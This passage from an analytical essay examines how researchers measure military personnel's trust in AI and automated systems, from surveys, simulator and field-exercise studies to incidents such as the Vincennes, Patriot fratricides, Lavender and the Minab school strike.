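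This is partly because of the questionnaire, which has seven statements about AI in general, including that it is exciting, that it is sinister and that organisations use it unethically. Only one concerns expected performance: that AI is "on balance, more accurate than humans". For that statement, Kahn and colleagues subtract the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed. The public scored +26.6 and the cadets −6.9. For the statement that AI is sinister, the public scored +6.9 and the cadets −32.8.

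The cadets therefore expected AI to be less accurate than the public did, but they were also less suspicious of it, and these differences largely cancel out in the total score. Lushenko's definition of trust is closest to the statement about accuracy. On that statement alone, the public trusted AI more than the cadets did, which is consistent with their behaviour in the experiment. Responses to one statement are weak evidence and do not prove that the belief caused the behaviour, but they are a good reason to publish results for single statements alongside the total.

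Even a perfect measure of attitudes to AI in general might predict little in these experiments. A cadet may think AI is often less accurate than people and still believe that this system, after extensive testing, is good at recognising tails and wing tips. It would be better to ask cadets how many of ten aircraft they expect the system to identify correctly.

### Experience with AI in nine countries

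Horowitz and Kahn used the original survey to look for the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They predicted that people with no background in AI would avoid its advice, people with a little would rely on it too much, and people with a lot would rely on it appropriately.

Switching after AI advice followed this curve. The predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background, peaked at 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. The pattern was stronger for familiarity, which depends on things like whether people have heard about AI in the news. As familiarity increased, the rate rose from 19 to 29 per cent and then fell to 22 per cent.

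Horowitz and Kahn call the curve's high point automation bias and describe people with the least background as averse, but the curve does not separate switches to right advice from switches to wrong advice. Because the advice was right only half the time, the ideal switching rate for anyone who could do better than guessing would again be zero.

Among people who had done badly in practice, those with a strong AI background went from wrong to right in nearly 70 per cent of the switches that affected correctness, compared with about 50 per cent for those with little AI background. This suggests that the first group had some skill in choosing when to take advice. It could also mean that their initial answers were worse, which would have given them more errors to correct.

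The expert end of the curve is also based on few people. Three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that reached almost 0.9, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 fully answered both questions in the knowledge quiz. An army that used the curve to decide how much AI training its analysts need would be relying on a small and unusual group.

Cadets were far more accurate in practice than the public and changed their answers less often. This suggests that military personnel do the identification task differently, although Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public partly because they saw no reason to expect a difference. Other findings from the public may therefore not apply to soldiers either.

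### Telling people how often a system is wrong

Armies have tested soldiers with unreliable identification aids for decades, so Kahn and colleagues' description of their results as "the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population" is true at most in a narrow sense. A combat identification system typically sends a signal from a soldier's weapon, and a transponder on a friendly soldier replies. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, Kogler (2003) studied how the reliability of such a system affects infantry soldiers who must quickly decide whether to shoot. Kogler tested only twelve soldiers, but they faced the decision that the aircraft survey only asks people to imagine. Kogler advised designers to concentrate on reliability in operations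 and on ease of use.

The aircraft survey described an adviser's testing but gave no error rate. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), some of them from Canada's defence research agency, tried giving one in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. Their 70 participants, all Canadian university students, looked for naval mines in sonar images with the help of software that drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. The software had two settings, both correct on 83 of 100 images, half of which contained a mine. It raised 6 false alarms and missed 11 mines on the low setting, compared with 12 false alarms and 5 missed mines on the high setting.

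Half of the students learned the false-alarm rate before each session. They trusted the software more than the other students did, but neither group's trust differed significantly between the two settings. That is reasonable for someone who cares only about total errors, but a captain who could lose his ship to a single missed mine should greatly prefer the high setting, because it misses fewer than half as many mines as the other.

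The students' instructions also misstated the error rate as 12 or 24 per cent of all trials. It was 12 or 24 per cent of the trials without a mine, or 6 or 12 per cent overall. Taken literally, the instructions made the software look worse than it was, yet these students trusted it more. They may have valued being told anything at all. If so, their trust rose more because of the candour than the number, and the increase was not calibration.

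Students who did not know the software's false-alarm rate reported mines more readily when the software did so, while those who knew it kept a steadier standard. But the software did not improve accuracy. After some practice, students got 84 per cent right without it, compared with 81 and 82 per cent with it. Knocton and colleagues suggest that telling users the false-alarm rate may improve trust and reliance, though the evidence is stronger for steadier decisions than for more accurate ones.

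### Drone operators who had to find out for themselves

*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with experienced soldiers in a more realistic setting, run at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Twenty-two Army drone operators worked in the simulator that the Army uses for its Shadow and Gray Eagle drones. For an hour, each operator searched a crowded civilian area for an important target. Meanwhile, a new system reported armoured personnel carriers, and the operator had to check each report before it disappeared. The system was 90 per cent accurate for half of the operators and 70 per cent accurate for the other half.

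Scores on two trust questionnaires, one of them the Jian checklist, did not differ significantly between the groups. Wilson and colleagues had expected a large effect and found a very small one. The operators may have misjudged the system, but they may also have had too little evidence to judge it. If it made ten reports in the hour, one group would have seen one false alarm and the other group three, while most of their attention was on the search. The checklist's questions about integrity and deception may also have made any difference in expected performance harder to detect.

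Answers to two individual questions did differ. Operators with the more accurate system agreed more that it analysed problems consistently, and that when uncertain they believed the system rather than themselves. The second question is close to what an army wants to know, since it concerns what an operator would do when she cannot decide. But when researchers compare enough single questions, some will differ by chance. Pandemic restrictions had also cut the sample below the planned 34.

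The operators took part in the evening, after working for more than 12 hours. Accuracy affected trust most among those who felt most tired. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired operators become more sensitive to a system's failures because checking it takes effort they would like to save. The 22 operators were split across two systems and three levels of tiredness, leaving fewer than four people per group on average, so this pattern is only a hypothesis for a larger study to test. The researchers also recorded how the operators used the system, which would have been a valuable addition to the ratings, but they report no results for it.

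*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) measured both reported trust and behaviour in a task where people looked for undersea threats with help from automatic cues. Trust ratings fell as participants grew tired or used the cues for longer, but their use of the cues did not change with tiredness. The ratings alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that tired participants were using the cues less, while the behavioural data alone would not have shown the fall in trust. Participants' use of the cues was reasonably well calibrated, yet those who were alert detected no more threats with the cues than without them, so well-calibrated use does not guarantee that an aid is useful.

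### When the system changes and trust does not

In the aircraft survey the adviser could change in every round, and respondents never learned whether its advice had been right. The survey therefore measures how people respond to an unfamiliar adviser after a short introduction to it. Soldiers usually work with the same system for months and see at least some of its mistakes.

In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory review how trust changes over longer periods. They report that a person's trust at one moment strongly predicts their trust at the next, and that a failure usually changes trust more than a success does. If a system's reliability stays constant, these adjustments also become smaller over time. That is sensible until the reliability changes, when trust can lag well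 behind the system's actual reliability.

Suppose a system's accuracy falls from 90 to 60 per cent when a unit moves from open country into a town. An operator who has learned to accept every answer will accept about 20 wrong ones over the next 50 images, instead of 5. If she then notices the problem, a questionnaire that evening will record low trust, and a researcher may call her trust well calibrated.

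Warnings might shorten the lag. Marusich and colleagues cite work in which people adjusted their trust faster when they received a cue that they were relying on a system too much or too little. Displaying the AI's uncertainty has improved decisions in some experiments, but they think it may be too soon to say whether it is enough to calibrate trust. They add that people may need practice with feedback before they can use such displays, so a single short experiment can make a display look useless only because its users are new to it.

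They recommend recording both ratings and behaviour, because the two may respond to change at different speeds. The aircraft task could easily be extended to do this. Cadets would work with one adviser for 100 aircraft and learn the right answer after each. The adviser would get worse halfway through, without warning. The researchers could then count how many more aircraft the cadets saw before their ratings fell, and how many before they stopped following the advice.

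## Measuring trust in exercises and operational units

Some researchers measure trust during exercises, with soldiers who handle the machines themselves, because the consequences of misplaced trust are more serious there than in a survey. A cadet who misidentifies an aircraft in a survey faces no serious consequences, but an infantryman who relies on an armed robot to cover his flank could lose his life. He may also have to carry the robot, repair it and explain its failures to his sergeant. One American programme of this kind belongs to a centre with "calibrated trust" in its name.

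### A centre for calibrated trust

The Pentagon's research and engineering office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023. The university's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* explains that no established standards existed for measuring calibrated trust in AI, and that CaTE would develop some. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*, the project received about $20 million. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, expected the money to last through fiscal year 2024 and hoped the 2025 budget would sustain the work.

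The centre took on a broader task than its name suggests. The Department of Defense slide set *Cognitive Autonomy* lists four lines of work: a framework of metrics for testers, experiments with soldiers, training for the workforce, and "ethics and security by design", which includes resistance to bias. Much of this concerns trustworthiness, which engineers can partly study without questioning soldiers. The work on soldiers' trust in armed machines went to the Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory in New Jersey.

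### Six events and 114 soldiers

Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe the laboratory's work with soldiers, most of them infantry. The machines were mainly small armed drones and armed four-legged robots ("quadrupeds").

| Event | Soldiers | What they did | How researchers measured trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Fought two battles on paper, with no robots and then with the robots projected for 2030 and 2040 | Questionnaires and focus groups after each scenario |
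| Demonstration | 10 | Assembled four types of drone, watched live drops and heard why some failed | Questionnaire after each drone |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and quadruped | Questionnaires, a focus group, and records of performance and reliance |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks | Questionnaires; 11 soldiers rated one armed drone at four stages |
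| Engineering event | 23 | Used a quadruped and AI planning software in platoon exercises | Questionnaires before training, after training and after the exercises |
| Live fire, drone | 18 | Dropped training rounds on static targets | Questionnaires before training, after training and after use |
| Live fire, quadruped | 6 | Practised with a robot that carries a gun | Questionnaires before training, after training and after use |

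"Trust" refers to rather different attitudes in these two groups. The 13 soldiers at the table-top exercise rated machines they could only imagine, much as Lushenko's officers did, whereas the 11 in the mock battles rated a drone they had launched themselves, in the dark, while other soldiers tried to stop them. Averaging the two groups' ratings would make little sense even if they had answered identical questions.

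Mezzacappa and colleagues also tried grounded theory, in which researchers build an account of a concept from what people say and do, rather than starting with a definition as most trust researchers do. They lived alongside soldiers for a month, from before the soldiers received the equipment until after the battles. They clipped cameras to operators' uniforms and fixed audio recorders to commanders' packs. These methods could reveal behavior that questionnaires don't cover, such as a squad leader praising the drone to the researchers and then sending a man to check a rooftop the drone had already checked.

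The researchers also used the live exercises to design the simulated one. The virtual environment had the same terrain, controllers and weapons, and it reproduced mistakes that operators and machines had made in the field. This is probably the best idea in the programme, because researchers can take a failure that happened once by accident and show it to every soldier at the same moment.

### Three broken drones

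The live-fire event for the drone came closest to testing calibration. Its 18 soldiers were in three groups that used the drone "with varying levels of successful performance". If their trust was well calibrated, soldiers who saw more successful drops should have trusted the drone more afterward.

The event stopped after all three drones broke. The quadruped also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers working with it could adjust its sights and finish a round of practice.

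Mezzacappa and colleagues call the broken drones "an important data point on Soldier trust", but the breakages are evidence about the drones' trustworthiness. Evidence about trust would be the soldiers' ratings before and after, and the paper, an overview of the programme, gives no trust scores for any event. It also does not say whether the researchers set each group's success rate or only observed it. This matters because, if the rates were not set, a clumsy group might cause its own failures and then either blame the drone or blame itself and trust the drone as much as before.

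This design could measure calibration if researchers also asked soldiers how many of the next ten rounds would land on the target. Suppose the three groups see 9, 6 and 3 hits in ten drops, and afterwards expect 8, 7 and 6. Their trust has moved in the right direction but not far enough, and the last group expects twice as many hits as it has just seen. Even that might be reasonable, because a drone that hits 60 per cent of the time in the long run will score four or fewer in ten about one time in six. A soldier who discounts one poor session is therefore not necessarily trusting the drone too much. Researchers would need many more drops to distinguish excessive trust from reasonable caution about a small sample, and these drones did not last long enough to provide them.

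### The soldiers' questionnaire

Mezzacappa and colleagues used published trust scales but also wrote their own questions, because they thought general scales miss what is special about trusting a weapon in battle. They consulted a major and a senior sergeant at West Point. In the new questions, soldiers chose between an AI system and a "battle buddy" for tasks where mistakes can be fatal, such as staying concealed, giving covering fire, watching a flank and avoiding friendly fire.

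Soldiers can easily understand a comparison between a robot and a buddy, but it measures only relative trust. A soldier who serves beside a careless private may prefer the robot and still think it is poor.

The researchers then ran a factor analysis on answers from the virtual environment, the mock battles and the engineering event, which had 67 soldiers between them. It produced four factors:

- whether the device follows the mission plan and works
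- whether it is negligent or dangerous
- how it compares with a soldier
- a group of positive questions about trust that "negatively loads into the model"

Mezzacappa and colleagues call the last factor odd and conclude that this version of the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust". They attribute this partly to confusing questions and to double-barrelled ones, which ask two things at once, such as whether a drone would find the enemy and avoid hitting friendly forces. A soldier who thinks the drone would do only one of these cannot answer accurately.

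The fourth factor may be less odd than it looks, because the direction of a factor is arbitrary. If all its questions have negative loadings, a researcher can reverse every sign and get an ordinary factor with positive ones. In that case, the factor might still measure trust, with higher scores meaning less of it. If some of the loadings are positive, or if soldiers who said they trusted the device also tended to call it useless, there is a real problem. The paper does not print the loadings, so readers cannot tell which is the case.

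The other three factors bear on the dispute about definitions. Only the one about following the plan and working properly resembles Lushenko's expected performance. Danger and the comparison with a soldier were separate factors, which suggests that soldiers do not think about armed robots only in terms of whether they work. But the factors depend on the questions asked, and researchers who ask several questions about danger will often find a danger factor. The sample of 67 people is also small for separating four factors.

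The centre's soldier programme has not yet produced a clear measure of trust, let alone of calibrated trust. Mezzacappa and colleagues deserve credit for reporting a result that many teams would not have published. The result fits the history of the older scales, whose factors changed when researchers moved from words to actual machines.

### Guidance without a finished measure

CaTE published a guidebook by Andrew Mellinger and three co-authors in April 2025. A research note, *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), describes it as advice on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, emphasising both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust. Although the advice on trustworthiness can draw on established engineering practice, the advice on trust is very unlikely to have relied on a finished soldier questionnaire, because Mezzacappa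 and colleagues were still collecting and analysing their data in 2025. They expected future funding for CaTE to pay for a full interpretation of the data.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) separates trust from trustworthiness and considers trustworthiness easier to measure objectively. Testers should find out when a system works, when it fails and when its performance is uncertain. The guidebook lists as a challenge that the department's measures of teamwork between people and autonomous systems are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

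It also covers only machines that act physically and explicitly excludes software that helps people decide. Testers therefore can't use it to find out whether staff officers trust Maven too much.

In a passage about policy, the guidebook quotes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This is a serious concern for a centre that wants to set standards for industry. Suppose the Army refused to buy any drone that soldiers rated below 4 out of 5 for trust. A manufacturer could raise the rating by improving the drone, or just by sending a more likeable instructor. A calibration standard would be harder to cheat in this way.

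### Fighter pilots and one bad wingman

Simulators trade some realism for control. Several studies use them to examine pilots who command collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside a crewed fighter. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes one in which Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues tested for the "pull-down effect", where one unreliable machine lowers people's trust in the reliable ones next to it. Earlier laboratory studies had found this effect.

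Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit. In each scenario, they watched four uncrewed aircraft for errors, reported anything unusual and chose one aircraft to strike a ground target. Each pilot judged 24 aircraft in total, of which four were unreliable, each in a different scenario.

The bad aircraft did not significantly reduce pilots' trust in the others. Giving the aircraft different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no apparent difference either, which surprised Lyons. He warned that the sample was small and that other researchers need to replicate the finding. A study of 13 pilots could easily miss a modest pull-down effect. The pilots also had instructions to look for errors in individual aircraft, which a pilot evading a missile may not be able to do.

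If the result holds, it is encouraging for calibration, but it also shows a weakness in questionnaires that measure trust in a group of aircraft as a whole. Suppose one pilot rates three aircraft at 6 out of 7 and the faulty one at 2, while another rates all four at 5. Both average 5, so a survey of their trust in "the wingmen" would find no difference, although only the first pilot knows which aircraft to send.

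Unreliable aircraft also made the pilots work harder, and pilots who trusted the aircraft more reported less workload. Trust may save effort, as the researchers suggest, but unreliability alone could produce this correlation, because a faulty aircraft both lowers trust and creates extra work.

### Asking during the mission

Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, point out that people complete most trust questionnaires after a task or between its parts, when their trust may differ from what it was during the behaviour researchers compare it with. They designed the Continuous Online Numerical Score, a trust rating that people can update at any time while they work.

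Despite the paper's title, its 28 participants used a simulation, and only 11 had served in the armed forces. They directed four or eight drones to find and supply survivors of a tornado in Houston. The system suggested flight paths, and every three minutes it switched between good suggestions and poor ones that led out of the search area or through smoke. Participants could inspect a suggestion before deciding, accept it without inspecting it, or dismiss it. When their trust ratings were high, they more often behaved in ways that suggest trust. However, anyone who inspected a poor suggestion could see the smoke on the map, so a low rating might have reflected their opinion of the last suggestion more than their attitude towards the system.

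Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, collected trust ratings in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience each flew four missions with four uncrewed wingmen against enemy air defences. In each mission, the wingmen's sensors picked up five signals, some from real targets and some from decoys, and a tablet showed a combined confidence figure for each. A figure above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check the individual sensors before deciding, and they learned after each decision whether they had been right. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet, which began to blink if they had not given a rating for 45 seconds.

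| Mission | Accuracy of the five recommendations |
|---|---|
| 1 | Three bad, then two good |
| 2 | All good |
| 3 | Three good, then two bad |
| 4 | All bad |

Trust averaged 3.82 in missions 2 and 3, where the recommendations were right 80 per cent of the time, and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4, where they were right 20 per cent of the time. The Army drone operators described earlier, whose systems were right 90 or 70 per cent of the time, showed no significant difference in overall trust. Trust ratings may therefore differ clearly between a good system and a terrible one but only slightly between a good system and a mediocre one, which is the comparison a buyer usually has to make.

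Scielzo and Lin also conclude that first impressions matter. Trust was significantly higher in mission 3 than in mission 1, although mission 3 had only one more good recommendation, and it did not differ significantly between missions 3 and 2, although mission 3 had two fewer. This looks like the lag that other researchers have found when a system's reliability changes. It is dangerous in mission 3, where participants went on trusting wingmen that had begun to mistake decoys for targets. One reason for caution is that the paper describes the missions inconsistently. In its summary of the design, mission 3 is bad throughout and mission 4 starts well, but the results make sense only with the order shown in the table above, which comes from the paper's analysis.

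The rating did not correlate significantly with how often participants followed recommendations or how accurately they identified targets. A longer questionnaire given after each mission correlated with both (0.48 and 0.41). Scielzo and Lin nevertheless write that both measures were related to performance, and they recommend the rating for future research. They work for CAE USA, the training company that helped develop the rating and paid for the study.

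### Heartbeats and eye movements

Tablet prompts asking pilots to rate their trust are distracting in combat, so researchers would like to infer trust from physiological signals instead. Ideally, the cockpit system would detect when a pilot trusts an autonomous wingman too much and show her more of the wingman's raw data.

Scielzo and Lin had participants wear wrist sensors. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the sensors' wireless signal, and procedural errors left usable data only from the pilots. The researchers compared heart rate within 30 seconds of feedback on whether a decision was right with heart rate at other times. The difference was tiny, at about 0.07 standard deviations, but statistically significant, as almost any difference would be with thousands of heartbeats.

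More importantly, the comparison does not separate high trust from low trust. It shows at most that pilots' heart activity differs slightly around the time they receive news. The difference could reflect trust, excitement at a hit, or the effort of reading a tablet while flying. Scielzo and Lin call the relationship preliminary, but even that seems to overstate the evidence.

Eye movements look more promising because a pilot who doubts a machine has reason to keep glancing at it. Scielzo and Lin report that DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme assessed trust from pilots' eye movements and their use of the interface to an AI pilot. They also describe work by Gibbs and colleagues (2024), who matched trust ratings from the tornado study with where people had been looking and built a preliminary model that could classify trust from gaze.

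Such a model is objective only in that a camera records the eyes. It was trained on people's own ratings of trust, so at best it predicts the number a person would have entered on the tablet, and it inherits any flaws in those ratings. A pilot may also stare at a wingman for reasons other than distrust, such as because it is the one about to fire or because she is tired.

To tell whether the pilot's trust is too high, the cockpit system would also need an estimate of how reliable the wingman is at that moment. The wingman can't reliably supply this itself, because if it has mistaken a decoy for a missile launcher, it has not detected the mistake.

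### Surprises that turn out to be right

Uncrewed wingmen now fly outside simulators too. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), a test pilot describes going from pilot to "something like a dog handler" with a single keystroke. His instinct is to stop the test when a machine surprises him, but with these aircraft he had to learn that unexpected behaviour can be correct.

"Perform as expected" is ambiguous when an aircraft takes a strange but better route. The aircraft deserves trust based on performance, but its behaviour weakens trust based on predictability. If a pilot stops the manoeuvre, a researcher who counts interventions would record him as relying too little on the aircraft, even though he acted correctly under the ordinary rules of flight testing.

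The Air Force faces a similar question with AI agents, software that carries out a series of steps on its own. Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting leaders and operators comfortable with agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Permissions change what an agent may do, so an airman can start using an agent more because a new rule allows it, even if he doesn't expect the agent to perform any better. Usage figures will therefore be as hard to interpret as the number of people with a Maven account.

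Public discussion mostly treats trust as something to increase. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports an expert's view that the Air Force must build trust in AI, as well as concern about fast and reckless enemy agents that may operate with less oversight. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, thinks simulations and exercises will be key to boosting operators' trust in uncrewed wingmen. He is probably right that exercises change trust. But if all three drones in an exercise break, trust ought to fall, and the exercise would still have served its purpose.

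### What a platoon can teach researchers

Razin and Alexander argue that testers must assess trust among the people who will use a system, and do so more than once. Exercises are well suited to both. The 11 soldiers in the mock battles rated their drone before training, after training, after the platoon's missions and after the company's. If trust rose in the classroom and fell in the field, the instructors probably oversold the drone. A single survey at the end would miss this. Exercises also add consequences that a survey cannot, such as losing a battle or having to carry a heavy robot home, though nobody in them faces an enemy who is trying to kill them.

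The main drawback is that 11 soldiers from one platoon provide much less information than 11 from different platoons, because they share a sergeant and an instructor and all watch the same drone crash. If 30 per cent of the variation in soldiers' ratings comes from differences between platoons, 11 soldiers from one platoon provide about as much information as three from separate platoons (11 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.3) = 2.75). Mezzacappa and colleagues' 114 soldiers are spread over six events, several machines and changing versions of the questionnaire, so the useful sample for any one question is far smaller than 114.

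Exercises also rarely have a comparison group, so if trust falls in the third week, the cause may be the drone's poor performance or the soldiers being cold and tired. The Army uses the mock battles to evaluate equipment from different companies, and passes soldiers' feedback to developers and decision-makers. A soldier who knows this may give a drone a low trust score because he wants a lighter one.

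Secrecy makes this harder to check. The laboratory held its table-top focus groups in a classified space and had to screen the transcripts for sensitive information. Some of that secrecy is unavoidable when soldiers discuss how they would fight in 2040. But publishing the factor loadings would reveal nothing about the weapons and would let other researchers see whether the fourth factor was trust.

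## What incidents in war can show about trust

Commentators often cite accidents in war as evidence that soldiers trust their systems too much or too little. Checking such a claim requires knowing what the users expected of the system, what it could do in those conditions, and what the users did. Investigators can usually establish what the users did, and sometimes what the system could do. They rarely have good evidence of what the users expected, because nobody measures users' trust shortly before an accident.

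### The Vincennes: opposite lessons from one accident

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner accurately. According to the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the system's recordings show the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members reported that it was descending and that it had sent a code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had only a few minutes to decide whether to fire.

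Aegis displayed the airliner's position, speed, altitude and code, but it did not label the aircraft an airliner, and the ship was tracking it as an "assumed enemy". Some people cite the incident as a case of too little trust, in which the crew overrode a system that had classified the airliner correctly, but this slightly overstates what Aegis did. In *Wired for War* (2009), P. W. Singer draws the opposite lesson, that the crew trusted the computer, whose symbol suggested an enemy, over hard data that suggested otherwise.

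The record gives little support to either reading. An officer who calls out "descending" while the altitude figures are rising is more likely to have misread the figures than to disbelieve them. Aegis did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to remember the last altitude and compare it with the next. The Navy's investigation blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people fit what they see to the attack they expect, and neither of these is an attitude towards Aegis.

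### Patriot crews in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado in March 2003, killing both airmen, and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing the pilot. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The evidence of what the system could do is better here. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that exercises had already revealed this weakness. It also found that the Army had trained operators to trust Patriot's software.

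Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have given about four false missile warnings alongside the nine correct ones. Nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. A crew that knew only how rarely the software misclassified an aircraft would trust its warnings far too much.

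The crews' expectations are less clear. The crew that hit the Tornado had about a minute to decide and believed a missile was heading for their radar. An officer in that position who thinks a warning has an even chance of being false may still fire, since waiting could kill his whole crew. In the F/A-18 case, perhaps nobody decided to fire. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers made ready while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired. If so, a researcher would be wrong to record this as a crew following advice.

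### Lavender and an error rate the army accepted

Citing Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported in April 2024 that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they had spent as little as 20 seconds on a name, mostly to confirm that the target was male. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises the report as showing that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp", although the system was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

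Approval within 20 seconds may reflect calibrated trust, even though it looks like over-trust. The same officers said that the army had checked a sample of Lavender's names, found about 90 per cent correct, and then authorised its wide use. By later accounts, commanders had set the confidence levels that the army would accept. If that is right, an officer who approved names quickly may have expected 90 of every 100 to be correct, and his trust would match what the army's check had found. He would have approved the names because his superiors had decided that ten mistakes in 100 were tolerable, which over 37,000 names comes to about 3,700 people.

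Lavender would also have performed "as expected" in Lushenko's sense. The objection to it is mainly moral, and more accurate beliefs about the software would not have resolved it.

The 90 per cent figure is uncertain. One officer told +972 that the number of names depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and that a broader definition brought in police and civil-defence workers. The system's accuracy therefore depended partly on a definition that people kept changing.

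Writers also report the error rate in incompatible ways. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) gives Lavender "false-positive rates of 10–20%". Strictly, a false-positive rate is the share of innocent people whom a system marks. If Lavender had screened 500,000 men who were not militants, a rate of 10 per cent would have produced 50,000 wrong names, more than the total number of names it reportedly produced. Mackiewicz probably means the share of marked people who were innocent, which is what an officer needs to know when deciding whether to approve a name.

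### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during classes. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base, but satellite images in a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015.

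The Pentagon has not published its findings. A letter from senators cites press reports that investigators submitted their work in April (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still called the investigation "ongoing" on 20 October (quoted in Rupar, 2026), and Newsweek reported that the findings remained unreleased on 26 November. Nearly everything known about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters.

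Their accounts agree that the data was old. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The databases also displayed alerts that information on Iranian targets needed rechecking. Three sources told CNN that the military ignored these alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, an account of the CNN report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that Pentagon leaders kept pressing for more targets. Analysts therefore updated the data on mobile threats first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and left the data on many lower-priority sites unchanged.

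Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the internal review, put more of the blame on trust in AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their account. Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, and some personnel at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the site. Crust News, citing a later Bloomberg report, says the unpublished findings list flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI.

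A commander who overrides a warning that his information is old knows he is taking a risk, so too much confidence is not the obvious explanation for his decision. A staff officer who never saw the warning and assumed that Maven had checked the site had too much confidence. Both accounts can be true if they concern different people, but nobody can say how much each contributed without the full findings.

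Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports almost the opposite view. His sources, among them former military officials, say that human analysts put the compound on a target list and failed to notice changes in the imagery. Software that compares satellite images could have helped if a reviewer had flagged the site for such a check. On this view, the military relied on AI too little. His article appeared in March, months before Bloomberg's account. The two accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest, because a site from a list that people compiled can still reach a commander as a recommendation from Maven.

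The companies and officials have mostly defended the technology or its use:

- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September report *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Keating reports that the company has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before it makes a recommendation.
- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told The Next Web in June that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what role, if any, the company's Claude model had played in the strike, although the military was reportedly using Claude within Maven.
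- Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes him. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

Critics reply that faster decisions leave less time to catch mistakes. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare also quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, whether or not AI was involved. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

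American forces struck about 1,000 targets that day, or one every 86 seconds. But reviewers normally look over such targets one or two days ahead, according to Albergotti's sources, and many people can work in parallel, so the average shows very little about how long anyone spent considering the school.

### The Chinese ship

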